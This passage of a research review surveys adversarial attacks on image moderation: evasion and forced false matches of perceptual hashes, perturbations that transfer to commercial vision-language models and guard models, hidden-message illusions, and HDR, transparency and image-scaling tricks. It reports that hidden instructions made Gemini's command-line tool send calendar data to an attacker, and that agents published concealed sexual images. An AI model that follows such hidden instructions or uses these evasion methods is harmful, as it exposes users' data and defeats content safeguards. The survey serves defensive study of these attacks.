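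Madden's limit of 5,000 queries does not correspond to any real system. The researchers say slow software limited how many queries they could make. An attacker with the program on their own device can make hundreds of thousands of queries for free, while someone uploading to a server normally receives no hash. The result therefore shows that evading PDQ takes many queries, but not that PDQ would be safe on a user's device.

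The damage limit may also be stricter than some attackers need, since the promoters of pornographic advertisements used plainly visible alterations. A change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, so it may be visible, although Jain and colleagues call it imperceptible.

The best attack by Madden's group succeeded on 92% of pictures, so their own results don't support the claim that PhotoDNA is robust. The figure is also hard to interpret, because they counted changed bits, whereas Prokos's group added up how much each of the 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA hash changed. If one of these numbers goes from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits change even though its value has barely changed. A picture could therefore count as evading PhotoDNA in Madden's test and still match under Prokos's measure.

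For NeuralHash, the attacker's access to the hash function matters most. Madden's group allowed only black-box attacks, reasoning that companies keep their hash functions secret and that Apple had since updated NeuralHash. But Struppek's group had obtained the earlier version from an ordinary computer, and attackers could obtain a new version the same way if Apple installed it on users' devices.

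Madden and colleagues also proposed a defence that randomly flips 10% of the hash bits, which makes a gradient harder to estimate. The defence reduced evasion of PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, but it also moves the hash of an exact copy 10% away from the listed one, so the platform would have to accept looser matches. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents DualShield, a defence for existing hashes that requires no retraining, and evaluates it on eight hash systems against attackers who know about the defence. Its check for accidental matches uses 2,000 random pairs of pictures per hash, which is too few to measure the rare errors that matter to a platform comparing billions of pictures with a long list.

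### When an innocent picture matches

Unlike evasion, a forced false match harms innocent people, because it makes the system treat a harmless picture as illegal. Struppek and colleagues tried to alter 10,000 photographs so that their NeuralHash codes were identical to codes on a stand-in list made from 20,580 pictures of dogs, and succeeded with 90.8% of them. For each photograph, they targeted the closest code on the list, which is easier than matching a particular code.

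Prokos and colleagues tried to make the pictures in each of 30 randomly chosen pairs falsely match. All 30 attempts succeeded against PDQ. For PhotoDNA, they report 17 successes in the main text, but up to 27 in a comparison of different versions of the attack. They set their thresholds just below the smallest distance between any two of 157 different photographs, a very small sample. Jain's group estimated 1.6 billion false matches a day at the same PDQ threshold of 90, so a large platform could hardly use it. At stricter thresholds, the attack on PDQ visibly damaged the pictures. The attack on PhotoDNA left one picture only slightly degraded even at a distance of 342, far below the threshold of 1,800.

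Someone could send such a picture to frame the recipient, or send many to overwhelm a platform's reviewers. Prokos and colleagues also describe the reverse attack, in which someone alters an illegal picture to have the same hash as a political image. If the organisation that maintains the list accepts the altered picture, the system will flag everyone who shares the unaltered political image. An attacker who can see the system's alerts would then learn who shared it.

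Human review limits the damage from a false match on an ordinary server, because the company already has the picture and a reviewer can dismiss the match. But according to Prokos and colleagues, providers often ban reported users even if police later find that the match was false. With end-to-end encryption, a match can also expose a picture that the provider could not otherwise have seen, and a reviewer can't undo that exposure. Insiders are also a risk. In 2019, US prosecutors charged Twitter employees with spying on critics of the Saudi government.

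Struppek and colleagues suggest checking each match with a second hash function kept only on the server. An attacker can't optimise a picture directly against a function they can't query, so a picture that matches under the first hash would probably fail the second check. Prokos and colleagues found some support for this when they trained substitute networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ. None of the false matches they created on the substitutes carried over to the real functions. An insider with access to both hashes could still create a picture that matches under both.

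A second check that runs only after the first hash has matched can dismiss false matches, but it can't recover an illegal picture that the first hash missed. The server also needs a readable copy of at least the flagged pictures to compute the second hash. Struppek and colleagues therefore argue that the method undermines the privacy that on-device scanning was supposed to protect.

### Hash matching and the law in 2026

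Hash matching on servers is widespread. Madden and colleagues report that over 70 companies, including Cloudflare and Dropbox, use PhotoDNA. In 2023, Prokos and colleagues wrote that they knew of no platform that stored a list of image hashes on users' devices and matched images there.

European Union privacy rules restrict even voluntary scanning of private messages by providers. A temporary exemption from 2021 allowed providers to look for child sexual abuse material, but it expired on 3 April 2026. In July 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to a new exemption that runs until 3 April 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reports that the new exemption excludes messaging services that use or will use end-to-end encryption. The exemption therefore does not permit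 on-device scanning in those services.

Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) reports that in March the European Parliament wanted to limit detection to known material and to content that users or trusted organisations had flagged. More than 800 scientists and researchers told Parliament in an open letter that current systems could not reliably detect even known material across hundreds of millions of users.

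The EU is still negotiating a permanent law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would let authorities order providers to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Mondaq's *Chat Control* recounts that member states considered scanning on the user's device before encryption, with the user's consent, but could not agree. In October 2025, Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, proposed dropping the compulsory orders. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Council and Parliament still disagreed over whether to let services scan all users voluntarily or require them to scan only suspects.

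## Vision-language moderators and perturbations that transfer to them, 2024 to 2026

A hash list can only catch pictures that someone has already identified, so platforms need classifiers for everything else. In 2024, companies began to release moderators built on large vision-language models. These can apply a written policy that covers many kinds of content, whereas earlier classifiers mostly looked for one kind, such as nudity or violence.

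### From nudity detectors to written policies

A nudity detector scores pictures only for nudity, so a platform that also wants to remove violent pictures needs a second classifier with its own labelled examples. A vision-language model takes the picture and the platform's rules as input and outputs whether the picture breaks any of them, so the platform can change a rule by rewriting a sentence. The model can also read the words in a meme and relate them to the picture, which matters when neither is offensive alone.

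*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies increasingly place a separate guard model in front of a chatbot or image editor. The guard model checks the image and text of each request, then passes the request on or rejects it under a named category. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is an open guard model. OpenAI's moderation service for text and images runs on a version of its general model GPT-4o, according to *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026).

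Wide general knowledge doesn't automatically protect a moderation model against evasion. *Yuvion VL* (2026) points out that ordinary training includes few evasion tricks, such as putting prohibited text in a small watermark. The developers therefore trained their family of moderation models to tell apart groups of similar-looking pictures that the models had confused.

### Older and newer classifiers on the same pictures

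*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five older classifiers with three vision-language models on 10,146 pictures, about half from the web and half AI-generated. Annotators labelled 4,048 of the pictures unsafe under eleven categories from an OpenAI content policy. They agreed only moderately (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some pictures have no clear right answer. The peer-reviewed version appeared at a computer security conference in October 2025.

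The researchers scored each classifier by F1 = 2pr / (p + r), where p is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe and r is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best, with 0.709 over all eleven categories. Two small open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, scored 0.559 and 0.549. None of the older classifiers covered every category, but two of them combined, Q16 and NudeNet, scored 0.665 on the ten they covered, higher than either small open model scored on all eleven. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images than Q16 (14.4% against 30.6%) but wrongly flagged far more harmless ones (42.5% against 16.6%). Classifying a thousand pictures with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes.

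For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues took pictures that a classifier had judged correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps. They had full access to the models and used random noise, PGD and DeepFool, a gradient method that moves a picture towards the nearest boundary between categories. The table gives the share of web pictures that each classifier still judged correctly.

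| Classifier | Random noise | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| SD_Filter | 100% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA (vision-language) | 94.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP (vision-language) | 99.5% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models are more robust, and PGD did have clearly more trouble misleading these models. But the averages behind this conclusion include random noise, which no serious attacker would choose. DeepFool misled LLaVA on more than half the pictures within the same limit, so PGD must have missed many alterations that would have worked, and a better search might have found still more. The researchers could not run these attacks on GPT-4V, the best moderator in the comparison, because OpenAI does not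 release its weights.

They also fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled pictures. This raised its F1 score to 0.844 on held-out pictures, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V, and it still judged 92.6% of the pictures correctly after PGD altered them. They had not trained it on altered pictures, so PGD may simply have worked less well on the new model.

PGD also worked against a dedicated moderator, Llama Guard 3 Vision, with a larger perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts that in Meta's tests, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

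### False alarms in guard models

An attacker can also make a guard model reject harmless requests. Shi and colleagues altered everyday photographs to do this. Someone could post such pictures on image-sharing sites, and the guard model would then block requests from people who used them in a chatbot or image editor.

The attacker can't know what text a user will add, so Shi and colleagues made the model's internal representation of each photograph resemble those of many unsafe pictures, rather than relying only on sample questions. They had full access to four open guard models and limited the perturbations to 16/255. On realistic requests that they had not used to find the perturbations, they caused false alarms 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of photographs. On two of the models, they could also choose which violation was falsely reported, such as violence, and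 succeeded 77% to 81% of the time.

Only 0.7% to 3.7% of the photographs made for one guard model set off a false alarm in the other three. The paper attributes this to the different image encoders in the four models. Keeping a guard model's weights private therefore gives some protection, at least against an attacker who prepares pictures on a single other model.

### Transfer through shared image representations

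An attacker can do better by preparing a picture on several encoders at once. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP, the best-known public encoder, was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text to give each image an embedding similar to its text's embedding, so pictures of similar things also get similar embeddings.

Let f₁ to f_k be public encoders, x₀ the original picture and t a target picture of something else. The attacker looks for the altered picture x that maximises

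Σ cos(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(t)), summed over i = 1 to k

while x stays within the perturbation budget e of x₀. The cosine measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction, and equals 1 when they do. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with the original at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1). Their cosine is 0. An alteration that moved the original to (0.6, 0.8) would raise it to 0.8. PGD can carry out the search without sending a single query to the commercial model. If that model represents pictures in a similar way, it will tend to describe x as if it were t.

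In 2016, Liu and colleagues attacked several networks at once, but they could only target labels from a fixed list. An attack that uses embeddings can target any picture. It can also target a phrase, because CLIP places words and images in the same space.

Early attacks of this kind often failed on commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 22% success rate for an earlier attack on Google's chatbot Bard. When older methods failed, commercial models sometimes called the altered picture "blurry" or "abstract", which suggests that they had detected the alteration but could not make out its content. Li and colleagues matched one part of the picture after another to the target, so that the alteration picked up more of the target's detail. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and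 o1.

Matching the two whole pictures brought their embeddings closest together but transferred worst to the commercial models, probably because the search exploited peculiarities of the public encoders that those models did not share.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 method still worked on newer models, succeeding 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An improved version raised these rates to 60% and 97%, and reached 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The 2025 method used one random part of the picture at each step, and the gradients from successive steps were almost unrelated. The improved version averages over several parts, which gives the search a steadier direction. These tests check whether a model recognises the wrong content, so they don't directly measure how often a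 moderator would allow a prohibited picture.

### Why images that make a model disobey rarely transfer

Another kind of altered image, often called an image jailbreak, is meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images always worked on the models they were made for but hardly ever on others, even others with the same image encoder. Making an image to attack eight models at once did not help it work on a new model unless the eight were nearly identical to that model.

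Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They consider two networks that give the same output for every input. The first outputs w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. The second stores its representation in rotated form. Changing the input affects both outputs equally, because the networks agree on every input. But changing the internal representation by r shifts the first output by w · r and the second by w · (Qr), where Q is the rotation between the two representations.

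If Q is random and the representation has H dimensions, the best such attack on the first network typically keeps only about 1/√H of its effect on the second. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a picture affects the language part of a vision-language model more like a change to the internal representation than like ordinary input text. In their tests on these models, text jailbreaks could transfer widely, while image jailbreaks transferred only between models with closely aligned representations.

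This alone doesn't explain why misrecognition transfers, since a picture reaches the language model by the same route in both attacks. The difference probably comes from the attacks' goals. Models that learn from similar pictures and captions must represent a dog's appearance in broadly similar ways, but they can represent the decision to refuse differently. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that misrecognition transfers because it targets perceptual representations that different models share.

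They found some visible evidence for this. When they started from random noise and searched for an image that matched a short phrase, a recognisable figure and fragments of the words appeared. An alteration that contains the target's visible features can mislead any model that has learned those features.

### Trials on commercial models in 2026

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with this weakness. They use "AI authority laundering" to mean attacks in which a trusted model gives an honest answer about the wrong picture, and people or platforms then rely on that answer. The attacker needs public encoders and control over the picture, and sometimes over the question, but doesn't need to know the commercial model's weights, design or hidden instructions. The researchers used basic PGD on several versions of CLIP to show how little skill the attack requires.

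The tests covered six general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus) and image generators from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The trials below used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Task | Trials | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a public figure | 90 images, four models | The model names the attacker's chosen person | 22% to 54% |
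| Name a public figure | The same images and models | The model fails to name the real person | 84% to 96% |
| Judge a historical photograph | 8 images, five queries each, six models | The model calls the event fake | 38% to 100% |
| Edit a sexual image | 100 images, three generators | The generator accepts the request | 70% to 100%, by generator and type of target |
| Edit an image under a rule protecting certain people | 100 images for each of two rules, one generator per rule | The generator accepts the request | 81% and 86% |

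The range of 22% to 100% in Zhang and colleagues' summary comes from the naming and sexual-image tasks. An average would mean little because the attacks had very different goals. For example, making a model fail to recognise someone was much easier than making it name a particular other person.

The researchers also tested two commercial detectors of sexual images. Both flagged all ten original images, with an average confidence above 98%, but neither flagged any of the 100 altered versions. This is strong evidence that the alteration can also work against filters whose internals are hidden, although all the versions came from the same ten originals. Four of the five older classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested were built on CLIP. If the commercial detectors are also built on CLIP, they may have been unusually easy to fool with images altered using CLIP.

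The researchers checked the image generators' output by eye, using samples in the last two tests, and found that it still showed what was in the original. They suggest that the moderation step relies on the misleading embedding while the generator reproduces the visible picture. This would explain how a system can approve a request because it detects harmless content, then produce the prohibited content.

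The historical photographs provide weaker evidence of misrecognition than the naming test. The researchers altered the photographs so that models would associate them with the phrase "fake news", and counted a model as fooled if it called the event fake. But some "fake" answers may have been a reaction to the visible noise, since several models in another test could use such noise to pick out the altered version of a picture. Testing equally strong but unrelated alterations could show whether this happened. The naming test avoids this problem, because noise alone would not lead a model to name the attacker's chosen person.

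Other demonstrations used only one or a few pictures. Researchers made the packaging of an acne drug that can cause birth defects resemble that of a prenatal supplement, and several models then described the drug as safe in pregnancy. A browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, recommended a toy watch made of candy as more "premium" than real smartwatches. These examples show possible harm but don't establish a general success rate.

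### Why training a model to refuse does not help

We can write a moderator's decision as R(P(x)), where P(x) is the model's interpretation of image x and R is the rule it applies. Refusal training improves R, but the attack changes only P(x). If the model misidentifies a sexual image as a toy, even a perfect rule will allow it, since the rule should allow toys. A stricter rule would stop the attack only by also rejecting real pictures of toys.

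Refusal rules can still help when they don't depend on what the model recognises. Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the naming test because both refused to identify people in photographs. But when asked who was in an altered screenshot of a news article, both models named the wrong person in every attempt.

### Is the threat now practical?

Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples have become a practical security problem after a decade as mostly an academic curiosity. Their trials support an important part of this claim by showing that an attacker can mislead leading commercial models with public tools and an old method. They also describe a realistic case of the kind that Gilmer and colleagues looked for in 2018 but did not find. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give other people a false account of a picture needs the picture to look ordinary to them.

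The argument is weaker for moderation, since an uploader's audience usually tolerates visible damage. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimised alterations can show on high-resolution pictures at 8/255, and sometimes even at 4/255. In the naming test, targeted attacks almost never succeeded at 4/255. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise because the models could still read the words, and the drug packages needed a budget of 32/255. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by mentioning the target.

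The researchers call their success rates strict lower bounds, because an attacker can test several versions in private and publish only one that works. If attempts were independent, a 22% success rate would give an attacker about a 71% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because if one alteration to a picture fails, the next may fail too. The researchers also hand-picked suitable source and target pictures for their demonstrations, which could make those attacks look easier than they would be on a picture an attacker has to use.

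None of these trials measured how often people use such images. The earlier field study of pornographic advertisements found no optimised alterations, but it predates these models. Zhang and colleagues discuss what platforms should do "if" such attacks "start appearing in the wild". In February 2026 they reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok on the social network X, and they had received no response when they published.

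## Evasion without optimisation, 2025 to 2026

The attacks on commercial models in 2026 relied on gradients from public encoders, but evasion can also work without gradients. In 2018, promoters of pornographic advertisements evaded detection with noise and stickers. Recent tests point to three causes. A picture may look unlike anything the moderator was trained on. Its meaning may be visible only from a distance or at a smaller size. Or the moderator's software may decode the file into a different picture from the one on the viewer's screen.

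### Seven simple edits

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial moderation services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They edited images in seven ways that require no knowledge of the model. Three of the edits have a fixed form: removing the colour, inverting the colours, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, vary in strength.

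To compare the services, the researchers used 1,000 pornographic pictures. They submitted each one unaltered, then counted only the pictures that the service had flagged:

attack success rate = pictures flagged before the edit but not after it / pictures flagged before the edit

| Service | Flagged before the edit | Greyscale | Swapped channels | Inverted colours | Black and white specks, with a similarity limit of 0.6 |
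|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 1.77% | 3.12% | 43.97% | 45.53% |
| Google | 985 | 1.12% | 0.81% | 6.29% | 31.68% |
| OpenAI | 912 | 4.17% | 1.32% | 8.11% | 30.37% |

Amazon's service still flagged nearly all the pictures when they had no colour or the wrong colours, so unusual colour alone doesn't explain the 43.97%. Inversion also swaps light and dark, which probably matters more. People can usually still recognise a body in a negative, but a model may have seen few negatives in training.

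Enough blur or noise will destroy any picture, and a moderator is not wrong to stop flagging a destroyed one. Without a limit, one kind of noise eventually got every flagged picture past OpenAI's service. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a limit using a similarity score that compares the structure of two pictures at several sizes and equals 1 when they are identical. For each picture, they kept the strongest tested edit that stayed above a chosen score. The rates in the last column of the table thus exclude pictures that the specks had damaged beyond that limit.

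The score is only a substitute for human judgement, and no panel of viewers checked what people could still recognise at 0.6. The limit also did not apply to the three fixed edits.

The three inversion rates do not rank the services by overall accuracy. A service that caught only 100 of the 1,000 original pictures, but still flagged those 100 after inversion, would have an attack success rate of zero. The comparison included no set of harmless pictures, so it can't show which service wrongly removes the most. The researchers counted any moderation label from Amazon as a flag, but counted a Google category only if it was rated at least "likely". A different cut-off could change both how many pictures were flagged at first and how many escaped after inversion.

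OpenAI's service was less stable on other material. Inversion succeeded on 34.66% of the flagged pictures in a set showing sexual content, violence and self-harm, and on 21.47% of the flagged memes in a collection built to test hate detection. Averaged across the edits, self-harm pictures escaped most often within the first set. But before any edit, the service had flagged only 704 of that set's 3,010 pictures, compared with 912 of the 1,000 pictures in the pornographic set. Many of the 704 may have been so close to the threshold that almost any change would have put them below it.

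### Messages visible from a distance

A picture can also hide a word or symbol in its large-scale pattern of light and dark. Up close, the picture may show a street or a ruined building, but from across the room the word or symbol stands out. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested whether moderators notice hateful messages hidden this way. They cite a report that people had already spread such pictures online.

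The researchers used an image generator to combine 62 messages (23 slurs and 39 images of hate symbols) with 30 scenes, making 1,860 pictures. Three annotators found the messages in 1,571 of them. They saw the message immediately in 1,031 pictures and needed a blurred or smaller copy to see it in the other 540.

The test covered six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. Every picture was hateful, so accuracy is the share of pictures flagged. The best classifier, Q16, flagged 20.9% of the hidden slurs and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. No vision-language model flagged more than 10.2% of the slurs or 9.0% of the symbols. The table shows some of the systems, with their results on pictures that displayed the same messages openly.

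| System | Slurs, open | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, open | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

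The open messages are a control. OpenAI's moderation service missed nearly all of them, so its low score on the hidden messages is weak evidence that the illusions evade detection. According to *Old Tricks, New Models*, OpenAI's documentation lists hate as a category for text only. GPT-4o's results are much better evidence, because it flagged every open message and almost none of the hidden ones.

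The 10.2% and 9.0% both come from LLaVA-Next when it was instructed to look for large patterns step by step. Even these rates may overstate how much it detected. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to name the hidden message, LLaVA-Next correctly named only 1.5% of the slurs and 0.2% of the symbols. No model named more than 9.5% of hidden digits, so refusal to repeat offensive words does not fully explain the failure.

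Many of these models use a CLIP encoder, which was trained on captions that usually describe the obvious scene. The researchers found that CLIP's embeddings of pictures of the same scene clustered together, regardless of the message the pictures contained.

Blurring helps because it averages away fine detail. Suppose the pixels inside a hidden letter have an average brightness of 110 and those around it 140. If the scene's texture makes individual pixels vary randomly by about 60 steps, the 30-step difference is hard to see. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the random variation to about 6 steps, and the letter becomes clear. In Qu and colleagues' tests, blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These rates cover only hateful pictures, so they don't measure how often a model would flag harmless ones after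 the same treatment.

Newer and larger models had the same weakness. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in realistic scenes and in textures. In the realistic scenes, people read 99.0% of them, while GPT-5.2 read 3.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5%. The open model Qwen3-VL read 3.8% with 8 billion weights and 4.4% with 235 billion, so a nearly thirtyfold increase in size made almost no difference. All of these models have since had successors.

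Tu and colleagues then gave each model the original picture along with three filtered and shrunken copies. GPT-5.2's score rose to 50.2% and the small Qwen model's to 77.2%. The small model could evidently already read many of the characters but could not pick them out of the background. The extra copies nearly tripled the amount of input and raised the processing time from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds per picture. Scores on three ordinary tests of image understanding changed by at most three points.

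*SemVink* (2025) reports that zooming out helped models read hidden content, while almost all attempts to simulate squinting failed. A moderator may also read the content and still let it through. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) tests moderators on harmful content that is disguised but still readable to people, and treats failure to perceive the content and failure to reason about it as separate ways to get past a moderator.

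### When the viewer gets another picture

Two programs can produce different pictures from the same image file, for example when they handle transparency differently. Some files store an opacity value for each pixel, which a browser uses to blend the pixel's colour with the background. Software that ignores these values passes the unblended colours to its model. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, used this difference to show people one picture and a model another. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) describes the same weakness in video and suggests placing each frame on a black background before analysis, as standard players do.

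High-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs create a similar gap. They have brighter highlights and more detail in the shadows than ordinary photographs, but only some screens can show this. For compatibility, many HDR files contain an ordinary base picture and a gain map, a second image that specifies how much to brighten or darken each pixel. Leaving out small corrections, an HDR viewer computes

displayed value = base value × 2^g

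where g is the gain for that pixel. With a gain of −3, a base value of 0.8 becomes 0.1. With a gain of 3, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.8. The two versions normally show the same scene, but nothing in this formula requires them to. If the map has separate gains for red, green and blue, it can turn the base into an unrelated picture. Software that doesn't support gain maps simply reads the base.

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, tested six commercial moderation services in November 2026. They selected 100 sexual pictures that all six services flagged, both in the original and when exported from the HDR version as an ordinary picture, so the conversion had not made the content unrecognisable. The services did not flag the harmless base pictures. None of the six services flagged any of the complete HDR files.

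When the test was repeated on nine vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all of them detected the sexual content in every exported picture and in none of the HDR files. The models could therefore recognise the content, but their software had apparently given them only the base image of each HDR file.

The result of zero out of 100 shows that the software around these models ignored the gain map. It doesn't estimate how often the models misjudge pictures, because each system was in effect judging the same picture repeatedly. The colour files all used one harmless photograph as their base, and the greyscale files all used a plain white image.

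On the same test pictures, five of the six services missed the content in transparent files, but eight of the nine vision-language models detected it. Most of these newer systems seem to handle transparency as a viewer would, which suggests how such gaps close. None of them did so for gain maps, however, and each new image feature can open another gap.

The attack works only if the platform preserves the gain map and the audience has an HDR screen with enough spare brightness. Other viewers see the harmless base image, and a platform that converts uploads to ordinary pictures removes the hidden version. Shen and colleagues report that one major social media platform confirmed the problem, rated it high severity and paid them a reward. They did not measure whether anyone else was using such files.

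They also gave HDR files to five AI agents that could open files and carry out tasks. The user asked for something like a newsletter with pictures suitable for a general audience, and the files contained sexual pictures that only an HDR viewer would show. Four agents each published the pictures in at least 98% of 120 cases. The fifth, DeepSeek's, published them in only 31.67%, and avoided the rest by repeatedly inspecting the files' metadata. It took an average of 7.8 minutes per task, compared with about one minute for the others. Claude Code found the hidden picture twice, after noticing that a file was unusually large.

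### What resizing can reveal

Software often shrinks pictures before a model reads them, which can create another mismatch between what people see and what the model receives. A program that shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height must replace each block of 4 by 4 pixels with one pixel. Suppose 15 pixels in a block are white (255) and one is black (0). From a normal distance, the block looks almost white. A program that averages the block returns 239, which is also almost white, but a program that keeps only one pixel may return 0. An attacker who controls the pixels that count most can therefore make the small picture look different from the large one. More elaborate methods give several pixels different weights, which makes the effect harder to produce but not impossible.

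In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* showed that image-scaling attacks work on products in use. The security company hid written instructions in a picture so that they appeared only when the picture was shrunk. When a user uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool, the model followed the instructions and sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker. The tool was configured to approve such actions without asking. The company reports similar successes on other products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and the agent service Genspark, but gives no success rates.

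Trail of Bits needed no gradient from the model, because the calculation depends only on the resizing method. But the company had to work out how each product resized images, since programs implement the same method differently. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) instead refined their pictures using the model's answers. They report an 84.5% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures.

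How much a program shrinks the picture also matters. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 300 generated pictures with text hidden in foliage, fabric and other textures. They counted a picture as a success only if a commercial model missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after the picture was shrunk. These pictures resemble the illusions more than the trick with individual pixels, and the researchers do not claim that people can't see the text.

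| Size after shrinking | Average success on four models |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

The effect is therefore strong only when the program discards most of the picture. Some programs that read screens come fairly close to this. The experimental whole-page ad blocker shrank the width of a screenshot by a factor of 4.6 and the height by 2.6. Zhao and colleagues' test started from 512 pixels, so the width factor would fall between its 64-pixel and 128-pixel rows and the height factor between its 128-pixel and 224-pixel rows. The comparison is rough because what a model can read also depends on the final size.

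Shrinking a screenshot can hide content as well as reveal it. A letter 12 pixels high and 7 wide would shrink to under 5 pixels high and under 2 wide in that ad blocker's input. A person could read a word in such letters on the screen, but no model could reliably recover it from so few pixels.

Attacks that rely on individual pixels are harder to carry out through screenshots, because the browser may resize the picture to fit the page before the agent's software shrinks the whole screen. The attacker would have to predict both steps and the picture's exact position. Hidden text made of broad areas of light and dark should survive resizing better, but the two web agents that Zhao and colleagues tested acted on such text in only about 4% of cases.

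### What a stronger model could fix

Let d(F) be the pixels that the moderator's software extracts from file F, and let M be the model that judges them. If a harmful file F₁ and a harmless file F₂ give the same pixels, then

d(F₁) = d(F₂), so M(d(F₁)) = M(d(F₂))

for every possible M. No amount of training can separate the two files, because the difference never reaches the model. This is exactly the situation with the HDR files. Shen and colleagues decoded the base pictures from 800 of their files and found every pixel identical to the harmless originals.

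Inverted or noisy pictures are different because the evidence is still in the pixels. A model trained on such edits could learn to recognise them, although it might misclassify the next unusual edit. The same is true of illusions, as long as the model's input keeps the hidden shape. Qu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell hateful illusions from harmless ones, and it correctly classified 93.8% of held-out pictures. They do not report separating the messages used for training from those used for testing, so the figure may be a poor guide to how well the classifier handles symbols it has never seen.

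When text appears only after an image is shrunk, a model that reads better could be more vulnerable, because it would make out the hidden instructions more often. Trail of Bits therefore recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a program must shrink an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives.

One file may look different on an HDR phone, an older monitor and a dark page, so a moderator can't check only one version. Checking each version for prohibited content would catch the sexual pictures in the HDR test, but not a file that shows a person one email address and an agent another, since neither version is harmful alone. To catch that file, the software has to compare the versions.

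Platforms control what they publish, so they have the simpler option of converting each upload to a single picture without transparency or a gain map, moderating that picture, and sending it to every viewer. This closes both gaps, but it means giving up HDR photographs, which some platforms now promote as a feature. The platform must also moderate the picture at the size it publishes, because resizing it afterwards could bring the mismatch back.

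## First image attacks on agents that operate a computer, 2024 to 2025

From 2024, researchers tested whether an altered picture somewhere on the screen could make a computer-use agent click, type or run something that the user had not asked for. Unlike a platform, which can convert an uploaded picture before showing it to anyone, an agent has to work with the screen as displayed. That screen may combine the user's own windows with advertisements, strangers' posts and sellers' photographs, and the agent uses the user's permissions to act on what it reads.

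### The agent's loop

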